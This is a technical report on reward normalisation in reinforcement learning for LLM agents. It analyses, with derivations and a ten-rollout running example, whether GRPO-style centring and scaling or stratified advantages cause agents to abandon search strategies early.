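# Reward normalisation and exploration in reinforcement learning for LLM agents

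## What is being normalised, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned from text, mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, code and factual questions. The same training also produces agents, which are language models that call tools, such as a search engine, several times before they answer. Before adjusting the model, most methods subtract an average from the score, and many also divide by a measure of spread, a step called reward normalisation. In 2025 some researchers argued that normalisation makes agents abandon ways of working that they have not yet learned to use well. Whether they were right depends on what the subtraction and the division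 do.

### How one training step works

The model in training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over what to do next. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including any searches or other tool calls. In each training step, the policy produces a *group* of G rollouts for every question, and all the groups together make up the *batch*. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method at the centre of the dispute, used 64 rollouts per question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give 8 or 16 as the usual choice. A checker assigns each rollout a reward, commonly 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

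The aim is to make the average reward as high as possible. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, produces rollout y on question x, and R(x,y) for the reward. The direction in which to move θ is the gradient of the average reward J, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, work out as follows:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

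The sum in the middle runs over every possible rollout, which is too many to compute. The expression on the right is an average over rollouts that the policy produces, so we can estimate it from a handful of samples. The two are equal because the gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The formula does not require differentiating through the search engine, because the engine's results for a given query do not depend on θ.

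Turning the estimate into a training step gives REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here α is the step size, and in the simplest version the weight A is the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, interprets the gradient term as the direction that makes a rollout more likely and the weight as how far to move in that direction. A positive weight raises the rollout's probability and a negative one lowers it.

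With rewards of 0 and 1, the plain version learns only from successes and never directly lowers a rollout's probability. If all ten rollouts on an easy question succeed, it raises the probability of all ten. These updates cancel out on average but not in any particular sample, so they add noise. The usual fix is to first subtract a number, the *baseline*, from each reward. The result is the *advantage*, which is positive if the rollout did better than the baseline and negative if it did worse.

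### GRPO and its relatives

An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* objected that this network is typically about as large as the policy itself, and that it is hard to train when only the last token of an answer earns a reward. Its replacement was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which uses the group's own average:

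$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2$$

Here μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. Subtracting μ is called *centring*, and dividing by σ is called *scaling*. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage, so when an attempt fails, the update lowers the probability of a well-phrased first query along with everything after it.

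In this report's running example, an agent makes ten attempts at one question. In six attempts it searches once, and four of those succeed. In the other four it searches three times, and one of those succeeds. The five successes in ten attempts give a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Under GRPO, every success therefore gets an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of how many times the agent searched.

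Other methods change one piece of the formula. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the centring but dropped the scaling, along with a separate division by answer length. They argued that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and called their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". The leave-one-out method compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested it on language models in *Back to Basics*. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. They also proposed a hybrid that subtracts the group mean and then divides by the spread of the centred rewards across the batch.

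The table shows the result of applying each rule to the ten rollouts. For the two batch methods, we assume that 80% of all rollouts in the batch succeed and that the centred rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Method | What it subtracts | What it divides by | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | nothing | nothing | +1 | 0 |
| GRPO | group mean | group standard deviation | +1 | −1 |
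| Dr. GRPO | group mean | nothing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | mean of the other nine | nothing | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| REINFORCE++ | batch mean | batch standard deviation | +0.5 | −2 |
| REINFORCE++, group version | group mean | batch standard deviation of centred rewards | +2 | −2 |

None of these rules takes strategy into account. Scaling within a group also multiplies all ten advantages by the same number, so on this one question it cannot favour one search over three. It changes how much this question counts relative to the others in the batch.

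### Why a baseline cancels out on average

Plain REINFORCE and Dr. GRPO look like very different instructions. One ignores failures and the other punishes them. Yet as long as the baseline b does not depend on the rollout it is applied to, the two point in the same direction on average. The part of the update that the baseline contributes is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]&=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\&=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\&=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0\end{aligned}$$

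The last line holds because probabilities always add up to one. If an update makes some rollouts more likely, others must become less likely, whether or not their advantages are negative. The sign of an advantage is therefore a poor guide to what finally happens to a strategy. In the REINFORCE++ row of the table, the ten advantages add up to −7.5, but the probabilities of all possible rollouts cannot all fall.

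The group mean breaks the condition slightly, because it includes each rollout's own reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that centring on the group mean gives the leave-one-out update multiplied by (G−1)/G, and *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the same factor for the expected gradient. With ten rollouts (G = 10), the update points in the right direction but is 10% too small, which a slightly larger step size corrects.

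The three lines above cover subtraction but not division by the group's standard deviation. Hu and colleagues point out that the ratio is a biased estimate because its numerator and denominator come from the same few rewards. Bay and Yearick conclude that, of the steps separating GRPO from leave-one-out, only this scaling changes what the training maximises.

Real training also departs from the proof because the software that generates rollouts often runs a slightly different policy from the one being trained. It may compute probabilities a little differently or lag a few updates behind. Trainers correct for this by weighting samples with the ratio of the two probabilities, and they usually cap or clip that ratio to keep it from growing too large. Han and Hu show that after clipping, adding a constant to every reward does change the expected update. Subtracting the group mean fixes this if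 the weight applies to the whole rollout. If the code weights and clips token by token, as GRPO does, subtracting the group mean alone generally leaves some bias. They add that the mean is not the least noisy baseline, because longer answers produce larger gradients and length tends to correlate with reward.

### Three ways for a strategy to score badly

A *strategy* here is a distinct way of doing the task, which papers also call a "mode" or "stratum". In the example, searching three times is a *low-reward strategy* because it succeeds in one of four attempts, below the average of one half over all ten rollouts. One success in four could arise in very different situations.

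Searching three times may be a worse strategy, because the extra results may distract the model or the question may need only one fact. If so, training should move the model away from it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of agents that can call tools while reasoning about images, found that under standard reinforcement learning tool use fell towards zero while accuracy rose, and that driving tool use up to 100% brought only marginal gains. Someone who tracked only tool use would have reported a collapse of exploration. But the study also found that tools could help during learning even when the finished model hardly used them.

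A strategy with a low average reward can also include some very good rollouts. Suppose the one success began with a precise query that the next two searches followed up, and the three failures all began with a vague one. Then "search three times" is too coarse a description, and the narrower strategy that succeeded should become more likely. GRPO does give that rollout +1. Whether this is enough depends on how well the update can distinguish it from the three failures, which share much of its wording and all of its structure.

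Alternatively, the strategy may improve with practice. An agent that has rarely searched three times will combine three sets of results poorly, so its current success rate understates what it could reach. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes a "learning trap" of this kind in models that can operate on an image as well as reason about it in words. Early attempts at the visual operations fail more often than plain text reasoning, so the model stops using them before it has mastered them. The paper addressed this by giving the model a bonus for attempting the operations.

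*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the best illustration of the trap in these studies of visual tools. It compared training runs with the same data, prompts and reward for accurate answers. A model trained on accuracy alone stayed near one tool call per question. A model that had first gone through a stage rewarding tool use kept making three to five calls, although the second stage gave no bonus for them. The same accuracy reward could therefore sustain quite different rates of tool use, depending on the model's earlier training. A case for practice would also need evidence that the extra calls improved the answers, which call counts do not provide.

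Training on final answers can also increase tool use. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked models trained only on whether the final answer was right. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, the number of tool-call turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8, more than the study estimated the tasks could reasonably require. A general tendency to suppress long, tool-heavy rollouts would not produce this increase.

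Losing a strategy does harm if it can produce good rollouts that are not yet apparent, or if it would improve with practice, but not if it is simply worse. The rewards in a single group are not enough to tell which case applies.

### What "losing" a strategy can mean

Researchers use "lost exploration" for events that differ a good deal in how easily training can reverse them.

If an update reduces the share of three-search rollouts from 40% to 30%, a group of ten will still contain at least one about 97% of the time, so training can still reinforce them if they have become useful. If the share falls to 1%, about nine groups in ten will contain none, and no advantage formula can reinforce the strategy in those groups because there is no rollout to apply it to. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning has no success to reinforce if a model cannot produce even one correct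 attempt before training.

The policy can also sample a strategy and learn nothing from it. Bay and Yearick describe eight attempts at one mathematics problem. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attempts use computing time without changing the policy. This includes *all-fail groups*, in which a hard question may have led the policy to try the ambitious strategy at issue. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the share of groups with mixed outcomes during GRPO training and found that it fell below 40% late in the run.

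### Two measures and their blind spots

Papers on this subject rarely count strategies. They mostly report entropy or pass@k.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For options with probabilities p it is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. It falls as the policy becomes more predictable, even if the model has merely learned the right answer. Entropy also does not show which options remain likely. For example, a policy that searches once 60% of the time and three times 40% of the time has the same entropy over strategies as one with the shares reversed. Training logs usually give the average entropy over individual tokens, which is an even less direct measure of variety in strategy, because a model can vary its wording freely while always searching exactly once.

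*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For a question with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 to judge whether untrained models explore well enough for reinforcement learning to work. As the example shows, pass@k can mislead in either direction when used to measure strategies. If the observed frequencies are the true ones, pass@4 is 94%. If the policy then drops three-search rollouts and keeps its two-in-three success rate with one search, pass@4 *rises* to 99%. The loss would appear only on some other question, such as one where a single search never works and three searches work a quarter of the time. On that question, the same change takes pass@4 from 34% to zero, but an average over many questions can hide this drop. Pass@k also doesn't measure what a strategy would achieve after more training.

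It helps to report several measures, because a change to the advantage may have different effects on whether a model solves a problem sometimes, usually or always. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which used the arithmetic game Countdown, reported pass@32, average accuracy and the share of problems on which all 32 attempts were right, both with and without scaling. It found that scaling generally made the final model worse.

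### The claim, and four suspects

The claim under test comes from *Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained agents to answer questions with a search engine, and grouped rollouts into strata by the number of searches. They argue that judging all rollouts against a single average is an "apples-to-oranges" comparison. A rollout from a stratum with a below-average mean reward gets a penalty unrelated to how well it did within its own stratum. They call this offset cross-stratum bias. As a result, GRPO "may under-sample such strata even when they contain unexplored high-reward modes". They propose computing the mean and standard deviation within each stratum.

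This seems to contradict the three-line proof. If the baseline contributes nothing to the expected update, then subtracting 0.5 from ten rewards cannot, on average, steer the agent away from searching three times. Either the harm comes from something the average leaves out, or another part of the procedure causes it.

The strategy could be lost because of centring itself, in which case changing only the baseline should bring it back. The cause could instead be scaling, in which case Dr. GRPO should explore more than GRPO. Group size could also be the cause. With few attempts per question, a rare success may never appear when it would have made a difference, and larger groups should help even if the formula stays the same.

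The last possibility is that maximising average reward is itself enough to cause the shift towards one search, in which case changing the normalisation formula may not prevent it. One search succeeds two times in three and three searches succeed one time in four, so training a policy to increase average reward would tend to move it towards one search even with unlimited samples and no normalisation.

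## What the algebra says about a strategy with below-average reward

Zhu and colleagues put the blame on the shared average. Their argument starts from an identity that holds for any group of rollouts, however one sorts them into strategies. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of reward over the whole group, and μ_k and σ_k for the same quantities among the rollouts that used strategy k. The GRPO advantage of a strategy-k rollout with reward R is then

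$$\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}+\frac{\mu_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

This follows from adding and subtracting μ_k in the numerator. The paper also adds a small constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The fraction (R − μ_k)/σ_k compares the rollout with others that searched equally often, and σ_k/σ rescales it. The last term is the *cross-strategy offset*, called "cross-stratum bias" in the paper. It is the same for every rollout of a strategy and is negative whenever the strategy's mean reward is below the group's.

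In the running example, one search has a mean reward of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, and three searches have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The whole group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Rollout | How many | GRPO advantage | Within-strategy advantage | The same, rescaled | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, success | 4 | +1 | +0.71 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
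| One search, failure | 2 | −1 | −1.41 | −1.33 | +0.33 |
| Three searches, success | 1 | +1 | +1.73 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| Three searches, failure | 3 | −1 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The last two columns add up to the GRPO advantage. The proposed remedy, Stratified Advantage Normalization, uses the within-strategy column instead. The advantage of the only success with three searches rises from +1 to +1.73, and that of a failure with three searches rises from −1 to −0.58. A failure after one search gets a more negative advantage than before, because most attempts with one search succeed.

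Zhu and colleagues expect GRPO to under-sample below-average strategies because of the sign of the offset. They connect this with their own GRPO runs, which did not get past about one search per question. They kept the argument in the ICML 2026 version of the paper.

When rewards are 0 or 1, a success is never below the group mean, so the offset cannot make its advantage negative, whatever its strategy. The risk is that the offset discourages the decision to search again, and with it the strategy as a whole. With graded rewards, the offset can also penalise a rollout that did well for its strategy. For example, if a checker gave partial credit, a three-search rollout that earned 0.45 would beat its strategy's mean of 0.25 but still get a negative advantage against a group mean of 0.5.

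### What the offset contributes on average

An offset that lowers a whole strategy is a flaw only if it moves the policy in a direction other than towards higher average reward. The calculation used to check this is original to this report, except for one step, which is a lemma from the appendix of *Stratified GRPO*.

Let p_k be the probability that the policy uses strategy k on a given question, and from here on let μ_k, μ and σ be the true values under the policy, not estimates from one group. The average reward is J = Σ p_k μ_k, and the product rule splits its gradient in two:

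$$\nabla J=\underbrace{\sum_k p_k\,\nabla\mu_k}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \mu_k\,\nabla p_k}_{\text{choice}}$$

The skill term makes the policy better at each strategy. The choice term moves probability towards the strategies that currently earn more. Now take the offset alone, and average its contribution to the update over all rollouts:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\mu_k-\mu}{\sigma}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]&=\frac1\sigma\sum_k p_k(\mu_k-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,k\big]\\&=\frac1\sigma\sum_k p_k(\mu_k-\mu)\,\nabla\log p_k\\&=\frac1\sigma\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu)\,\nabla p_k=\frac1\sigma\sum_k\mu_k\,\nabla p_k\end{aligned}$$

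The second line uses the lemma that the direction that makes a rollout more likely, averaged over the rollouts of one strategy, is the direction that makes that strategy more likely. The third line follows by the same two steps as the baseline proof in the previous section, which eliminate μ.

The result is the choice term divided by σ. The rest of the GRPO advantage gives the skill term divided by σ, so the two sum to ∇J/σ. Calling the offset a bias is therefore misleading, because in expectation it is the part of the update that shifts the policy toward the strategy that earns more, in the proportion needed to maximise average reward.

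*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that with many samples GRPO follows the gradient of the success rate p, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Bay and Yearick get the same limit. Both analyses conclude that GRPO increases 2 arcsin √p, though neither discusses strategies. This function rises whenever p rises, so on a single question GRPO and Dr. GRPO move the policy in the same direction.

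Raw rewards carry the same pressure. To see this on the ten rollouts, suppose that one adjustable number, the log-odds of searching three times, controls the choice, and that the policy searches three times with probability 0.4. Making a three-search rollout more likely raises the log-odds in proportion to 0.6, and making a one-search rollout more likely lowers them in proportion to 0.4. Multiplying by the advantages gives:

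| Method | From the four three-search rollouts | From the six one-search rollouts | Average over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.10 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.10 |
| GRPO | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.20 |
| Stratified | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under plain REINFORCE, the three-search rollouts push the log-odds of three searches up. The successes with one search push them down harder, and the total is the same as with centring. The match is exact here because the sample contains three-search rollouts in the same proportion as the policy produces them. In other samples the two totals differ, but they agree on average (up to the factor of (G−1)/G from the previous section). So centring does not create the pressure away from three searches. GRPO's division by 0.5 doubles both that pressure and the skill part.

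This rules out the argument based on the sign of the offset. Centring could still do harm through noise, if a few unlucky groups lower a strategy's probability more than the average update would.

### What the stratified estimator optimises

Theorem 3 of *Stratified GRPO* gives the expected update when the advantages come from within each strategy only. Leaving out the small constant, it is

$$\sum_k\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k}\,\nabla\mu_k$$

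The purely stratified update contains no ∇p_k. The proof splits the update into a part for how the policy carries out a strategy and a part for how often it picks that strategy. The second part, the choice term, is zero because advantages within a strategy average to zero. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the step where "the structural part of the gradient is eliminated", and they present it as a merit. But without the choice term, the update contains no direct signal about which strategy to use.

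Suppose that neither strategy in the example can improve further. An agent that always searched once would succeed in two-thirds of attempts. But the stratified update would be zero on average, so the agent would keep searching three times in 40% of attempts and would succeed in half of all attempts. In the extreme case where all three-search rollouts succeeded and all one-search rollouts failed, every reward would equal its strategy's mean. Every stratified advantage would then be zero, and the agent would learn nothing from the group even though the better strategy was obvious.

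The frequency of a strategy can still drift under this update, but nothing in the formula directs that drift towards higher reward. Drift can occur because the same weights produce the queries, the answers and the decision to search again, so a change that improves one can shift another.

The remaining difference from GRPO is in the weight on practice, meaning the improvement of a strategy k. GRPO uses p_k/σ, and the stratified version uses p_k/σ_k. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.80 to 0.92 for three searches and from 1.20 to 1.27 for one search. The increases are modest because both strategies have a spread close to the group's. The increase is large for a strategy that nearly always fails. At a success rate of 1%, σ_k is about 0.1, so the weight is five times GRPO's weight in a group with a spread of 0.5.

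### Two meanings of "unbiased"

*Stratified GRPO* calls its estimator unbiased in several places, which can easily mislead readers who take this in the usual sense, that the average of the gradient estimate equals the gradient. Theorem 4 instead shows that within each strategy, the stratified *advantages* have mean zero and variance one, while GRPO's have mean (μ_k − μ)/σ. By Theorem 5, both kinds of advantage have mean zero and variance one over all rollouts together.

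Zero-mean advantages are neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct update. In the example, the advantages in plain REINFORCE have a mean of 0.5, but the expected update is exactly ∇J. A trainer could also ignore the rewards and assign each rollout an advantage of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Those advantages would have mean zero and variance one within every strategy, as Theorem 4 requires, but the policy would learn nothing from them.

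The paper also correctly calls the estimator "asymptotically unbiased" for the weighted sum in Theorem 3, but that sum is not the gradient of average reward.

Theorem 1 proves that subtracting strategy means gives advantages with less variance than subtracting the group mean, and that the difference equals the variance between the strategies' means. In the example, the variance falls from 0.250 to 0.208. The theorem covers the spread of the advantages, not the noise in the resulting update. The 0.042 reduction comes from removing the reward differences between strategies that the choice term uses.

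There is a place where the stratified baseline costs nothing. A baseline for a particular token may depend on anything that came before that token, by the same three-line proof as in the previous section. Once the agent has begun its final answer, the number of searches is settled, so for the words of that answer the strategy's mean is a legitimate baseline and may well be a less noisy one. For the earlier decision whether to search again, it is not legitimate, because that decision helps to determine which mean applies. Because all tokens of a rollout share one advantage, the stratified method cannot have the benefit without the cost. (This argument, too, is this report's own.)

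### What blending restores

Zhu and colleagues do not use the purely stratified advantage in their final method. They mix it with the ordinary one:

$$A_{\text{blend}}=\alpha\,A_{\text{stratified}}+(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{GRPO}}$$

They set α to 0.8 for a 3-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions and to 0.6 for its untuned version, with eight rollouts per question. Their reason is that a strategy with only one or two rollouts in a group yields a noisy mean. A lone rollout has a worse problem than noise, because it is its own average and its stratified advantage is therefore zero even if it is the only success in the group. This happens most often to rare strategies.

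Another reason comes from the two-part gradient, where the stratified advantage contributes nothing to the choice term. The blend therefore keeps a fraction (1 − α) of GRPO's pressure between strategies, which is 20% when α is 0.8 and 40% when α is 0.6. In the running example, with α at 0.8, three-search rollouts have an average advantage of −0.1, compared with −0.5 under GRPO. The one success gets +1.59 and each of the three failures gets −0.66.

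The blend that Zhu and colleagues recommend therefore still makes below-average strategies less likely, but more slowly, while learning within each strategy continues at full strength or slightly above. In their tests, the blend also scored higher on average than pure stratification. We would expect this result under either reason for blending, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

### A race between choice and skill

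A weakness of the choice term is that it compares strategies at their current success rates. The correct gradient of the current average reward therefore moves the agent away from three searches even if practice would have made that the better strategy. Whether the agent returns to it depends on which changes faster, its probability of choosing three searches or its success rate when it does.

A small model, again this report's own, makes the dependence visible. An agent uses a strategy with probability q = 0.4. The strategy succeeds at rate m = 0.25, and practice could raise that to 0.8. The rival strategy succeeds at 0.5 and cannot improve. The average reward is J = qm + 0.5(1 − q). Let the policy adjust q through its log-odds, let m follow an S-shaped curve between 0 and 0.8, and let both parameters climb the exact gradient of J, with no sampling at all:

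$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\big[q(1-q)\big]^2\,(m-0.5)\qquad\qquad\frac{dm}{dt}=r\,q\,\Big[m\Big(1-\frac{m}{0.8}\Big)\Big]^2$$

The constant r is how fast the agent learns skill relative to choice. The share q falls while m is below 0.5 and rises afterwards. Because the second equation contains the factor q, an agent that uses the strategy a tenth as often improves at it a tenth as fast, so a falling share slows the improvement needed to reverse the fall. Dividing one equation by the other gives the exact lowest share, and numerical integration gives the time until the strategy catches up with its rival.

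| Relative speed of skill, r | Lowest share of the strategy | Time until it succeeds half the time (r = 1 counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1 |
| 1/2 | 16% | 3 |
| 1/4 | 3.7% | 17 |
| 1/10 | 0.02% | more than 4,000 |

If the share had stayed at 40%, learning at a quarter of the speed would have taken four times as long. It takes seventeen times as long because the share falls, so the agent practises less and less.

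In these equations, the strategy always recovers eventually. Its share falls roughly as 1/t, so its total practice keeps growing, though only logarithmically. Real training, however, has a limited number of steps and draws whole rollouts. At a share of 0.02%, a trainer who samples eight rollouts per question would see the strategy about once in 580 questions, so for practical purposes it has died out. The strategy also dies out if its ceiling is below 0.5, as it should.

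Dividing by the group's standard deviation on a single question multiplies both equations by the same number, which changes the speed of learning but not the path. In this model, the share therefore falls to the same lowest point under plain REINFORCE, Dr. GRPO and GRPO. The purely stratified update keeps the share at 40% throughout. The strategy's reward reaches 0.8, but the agent still uses the weaker rival 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.62. If the strategy's ceiling had been 0.3, the average would have ended at 0.42, whereas dropping the strategy would have given 0.5.

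With α at 0.8, the blend cuts the choice pressure to a fifth without weakening practice, so r becomes at least five times as large. An agent with r = 1/10 would then keep its share above roughly 16% instead of letting it fall to 0.02%. This effect is a better argument for the method than the one about bias. A trainer could aim for the same effect by slowing the choice in some other way.

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) did something close to this for a model whose first token selects short or long reasoning. The paper warns that if the choice moves too quickly to long reasoning, the model will not explore what short answers could achieve. The usual GRPO loss weights that first token by one over the length of the response, about 1/400 for a short answer and 1/5,000 for a long one. *Thinkless* instead gave it a fixed weight of 1/1,000 and averaged the remaining tokens separately. The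 model collapsed early into one mode under the usual loss, and the revised loss prevented this. Both versions subtracted the group mean and neither divided by the standard deviation, so centring alone cannot account for the difference.

### How fast each side moves in practice

Several experiments suggest that a model usually learns which strategy to choose faster than it improves at each one. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model two ways of doing arithmetic with scrambled symbols. Working forwards from the input suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards from the result suits problems that ask for an unknown input. At first the model picked between the two methods at random. Trained with GRPO, using groups of eight and longer problems than before, it learned to match the method to the problem within about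 40 steps. Its skill at each method kept improving long after that.

In the same experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also trained models that could use only one method. The forward-only model went from 10.7% to 11.0% on problems that ask for an unknown input, and the backward-only model went from 11.9% to 11.6% on the other kind. Neither mismatched strategy improved much with training, so abandoning them quickly did no harm here. The model that had both methods also never settled on one for all questions, since each was better on half of them.

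Practice raised the backward-only model's success rate from 39% to 96% on problems that ask for an unknown input, which suit its method, but only when the training problems were harder than the ones it had already seen. With easier training problems, the rate fell to 26%. The speed r therefore depends partly on the training questions.

In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) found cases close to r = 0. They sorted a model's solutions into patterns, such as checking after every step or only at the end, and measured each pattern's success rate by having the model continue a partial solution of that type. Reinforcement learning moved the model towards the more successful patterns, while the success rates of individual patterns sometimes barely changed. Their theory assumes that these rates are fixed, in which case a strategy that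 starts out worse than its rival cannot recover.

Even the best strategy can then take a long time to dominate. Chen and colleagues show that if the second-best strategy also earns more than the model's average reward, the time before the best one takes over may grow faster than exponentially as the best strategy's initial share shrinks relative to the others. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a three-option example without sampling noise. Starting with 5% on the best option and 1% on the second-best, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two shares swapped, it first moved towards the second-best option and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

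*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies policies that must learn several things with shared parameters. When the policy generates its own training data, the learning speed on each component is proportional to J(1 − J), where J is the success rate, so a component with almost no success has almost no gradient. Supervised learning on the correct answers lacks the extra factor of J. In the simulations, progress on one component could hold back or reverse another and leave it on a long plateau. The plateaus vanished when a uniformly random policy chose the actions, which guaranteed practice on every component.

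A low share does not always lead to collapse. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model that could either call a tool or answer directly. About 27% of rollouts used a tool at the first step, and the share stayed between 20% and 35% during training. The tool-using rollouts for a question often all failed. Their within-strategy advantages are then zero, and only the offset remains. If some direct answers succeed, GRPO gives every tool-using rollout the same negative advantage, while the stratified method gives them all zero. The model cannot learn from such a group how to use the tool better under either method.

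The strategy with the higher initial reward does not always win either. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on solutions in several formats and then applied reinforcement learning. Most runs settled on the format that was most accurate at the start, but in one run the model moved almost entirely to the less accurate format, and its overall accuracy fell. That run used PPO, whose baseline is a learned prediction and not a group mean, so a policy can move away from a better strategy even without group centring. Zhu and colleagues suggest that PPO may have a similar problem if its learned baseline does not account for the strategy. The gradient above does not support that explanation of the average drift, because a baseline that does not depend on the strategy leaves the choice term intact, and the choice term favours the format that currently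 earns more. The reversal could still occur under an exact gradient if the more common format improved faster, or it could result from sampling noise.

Early rewards may not reveal how good a strategy will become, and no rule for computing advantages can get around this. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) studies options whose reward grows with each use. In its simplest example, two options improve at the same rate, but one stops at 1/2 after half of the available trials and the other continues to 1. Someone practising either option cannot tell which it is until after the halfway point.

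## What theory says about baselines and early commitment

A proof about the average update does not fully describe training, which estimates each update from a few rollouts and then draws the next rollouts from the changed policy. An unlucky group of rollouts therefore affects both the current step and the data for later steps, so two baselines with the same expected gradient can lead to different policies. Centring could still suppress exploration in this way, but most of the theory suggests the opposite.

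Theorists usually study the problem in a *bandit*, a one-step task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, each with a fixed average reward. The policy keeps one adjustable score per option, called a *logit*, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta_{a'}}}$$

In the running example, the options would be searching once and searching three times, with success rates that practice cannot change.

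### Committal and non-committal baselines

If the baseline is low, nearly every reward exceeds it, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, good or bad. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) calls this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the policy usually becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took. This *non-committal* behaviour can slow learning, but it also makes the policy less likely to get stuck on a suboptimal action.

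Their simplest case has two options, which pay 1 and 0. They trained the policy with the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters currently affect the policy's probabilities. Let p be the probability of the better option and b the baseline. A single draw then moves the log-odds of the better option in proportion to

$$g=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1-b}{p} & \text{if the policy draws the better option (probability } p)\\[2ex]\dfrac{b}{1-p} & \text{if it draws the worse option (probability } 1-p)\end{cases}$$

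The average is (1 − b) + b = 1, whatever the baseline. With b = 0.5, both terms are positive, so even drawing the worse option moves the policy towards the better one. With b = −1, drawing the worse option moves the policy towards it, making it more likely to be drawn again. Chung and colleagues ran this version 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy converged to the worse option in 5% of runs with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest. They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the policy has a positive probability of choosing the worse option forever.

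A trainer who adds a bonus of 1 to every reward and does not centre the rewards gets the same updates as one who uses a baseline of −1.

Chung and colleagues found that a low baseline can do worse than a high one even when both make the gradient equally noisy. The variance of the gradient is a quadratic function of the baseline, so it is the same at b* + 1/2 and b* − 1/2, where b* is the baseline that minimises the variance. They tested these two baselines on a problem with three options, worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that chose the best option less than 1% of the time and the worthless one about 88% of the time. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but some of the fifteen with the lower baseline settled on the option worth 0.7.

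Some runs also got stuck with b*, the least noisy choice, because b* can be below 0.7, and drawing the second-best option then reinforces that option. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 raises the probability of the best option whichever option the policy draws. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline leads to the best option with probability 1, despite its higher variance. They also tried the policy's current mean reward, which a group mean estimates, as the baseline. All fifteen of those runs moved to the best option, though slowly.

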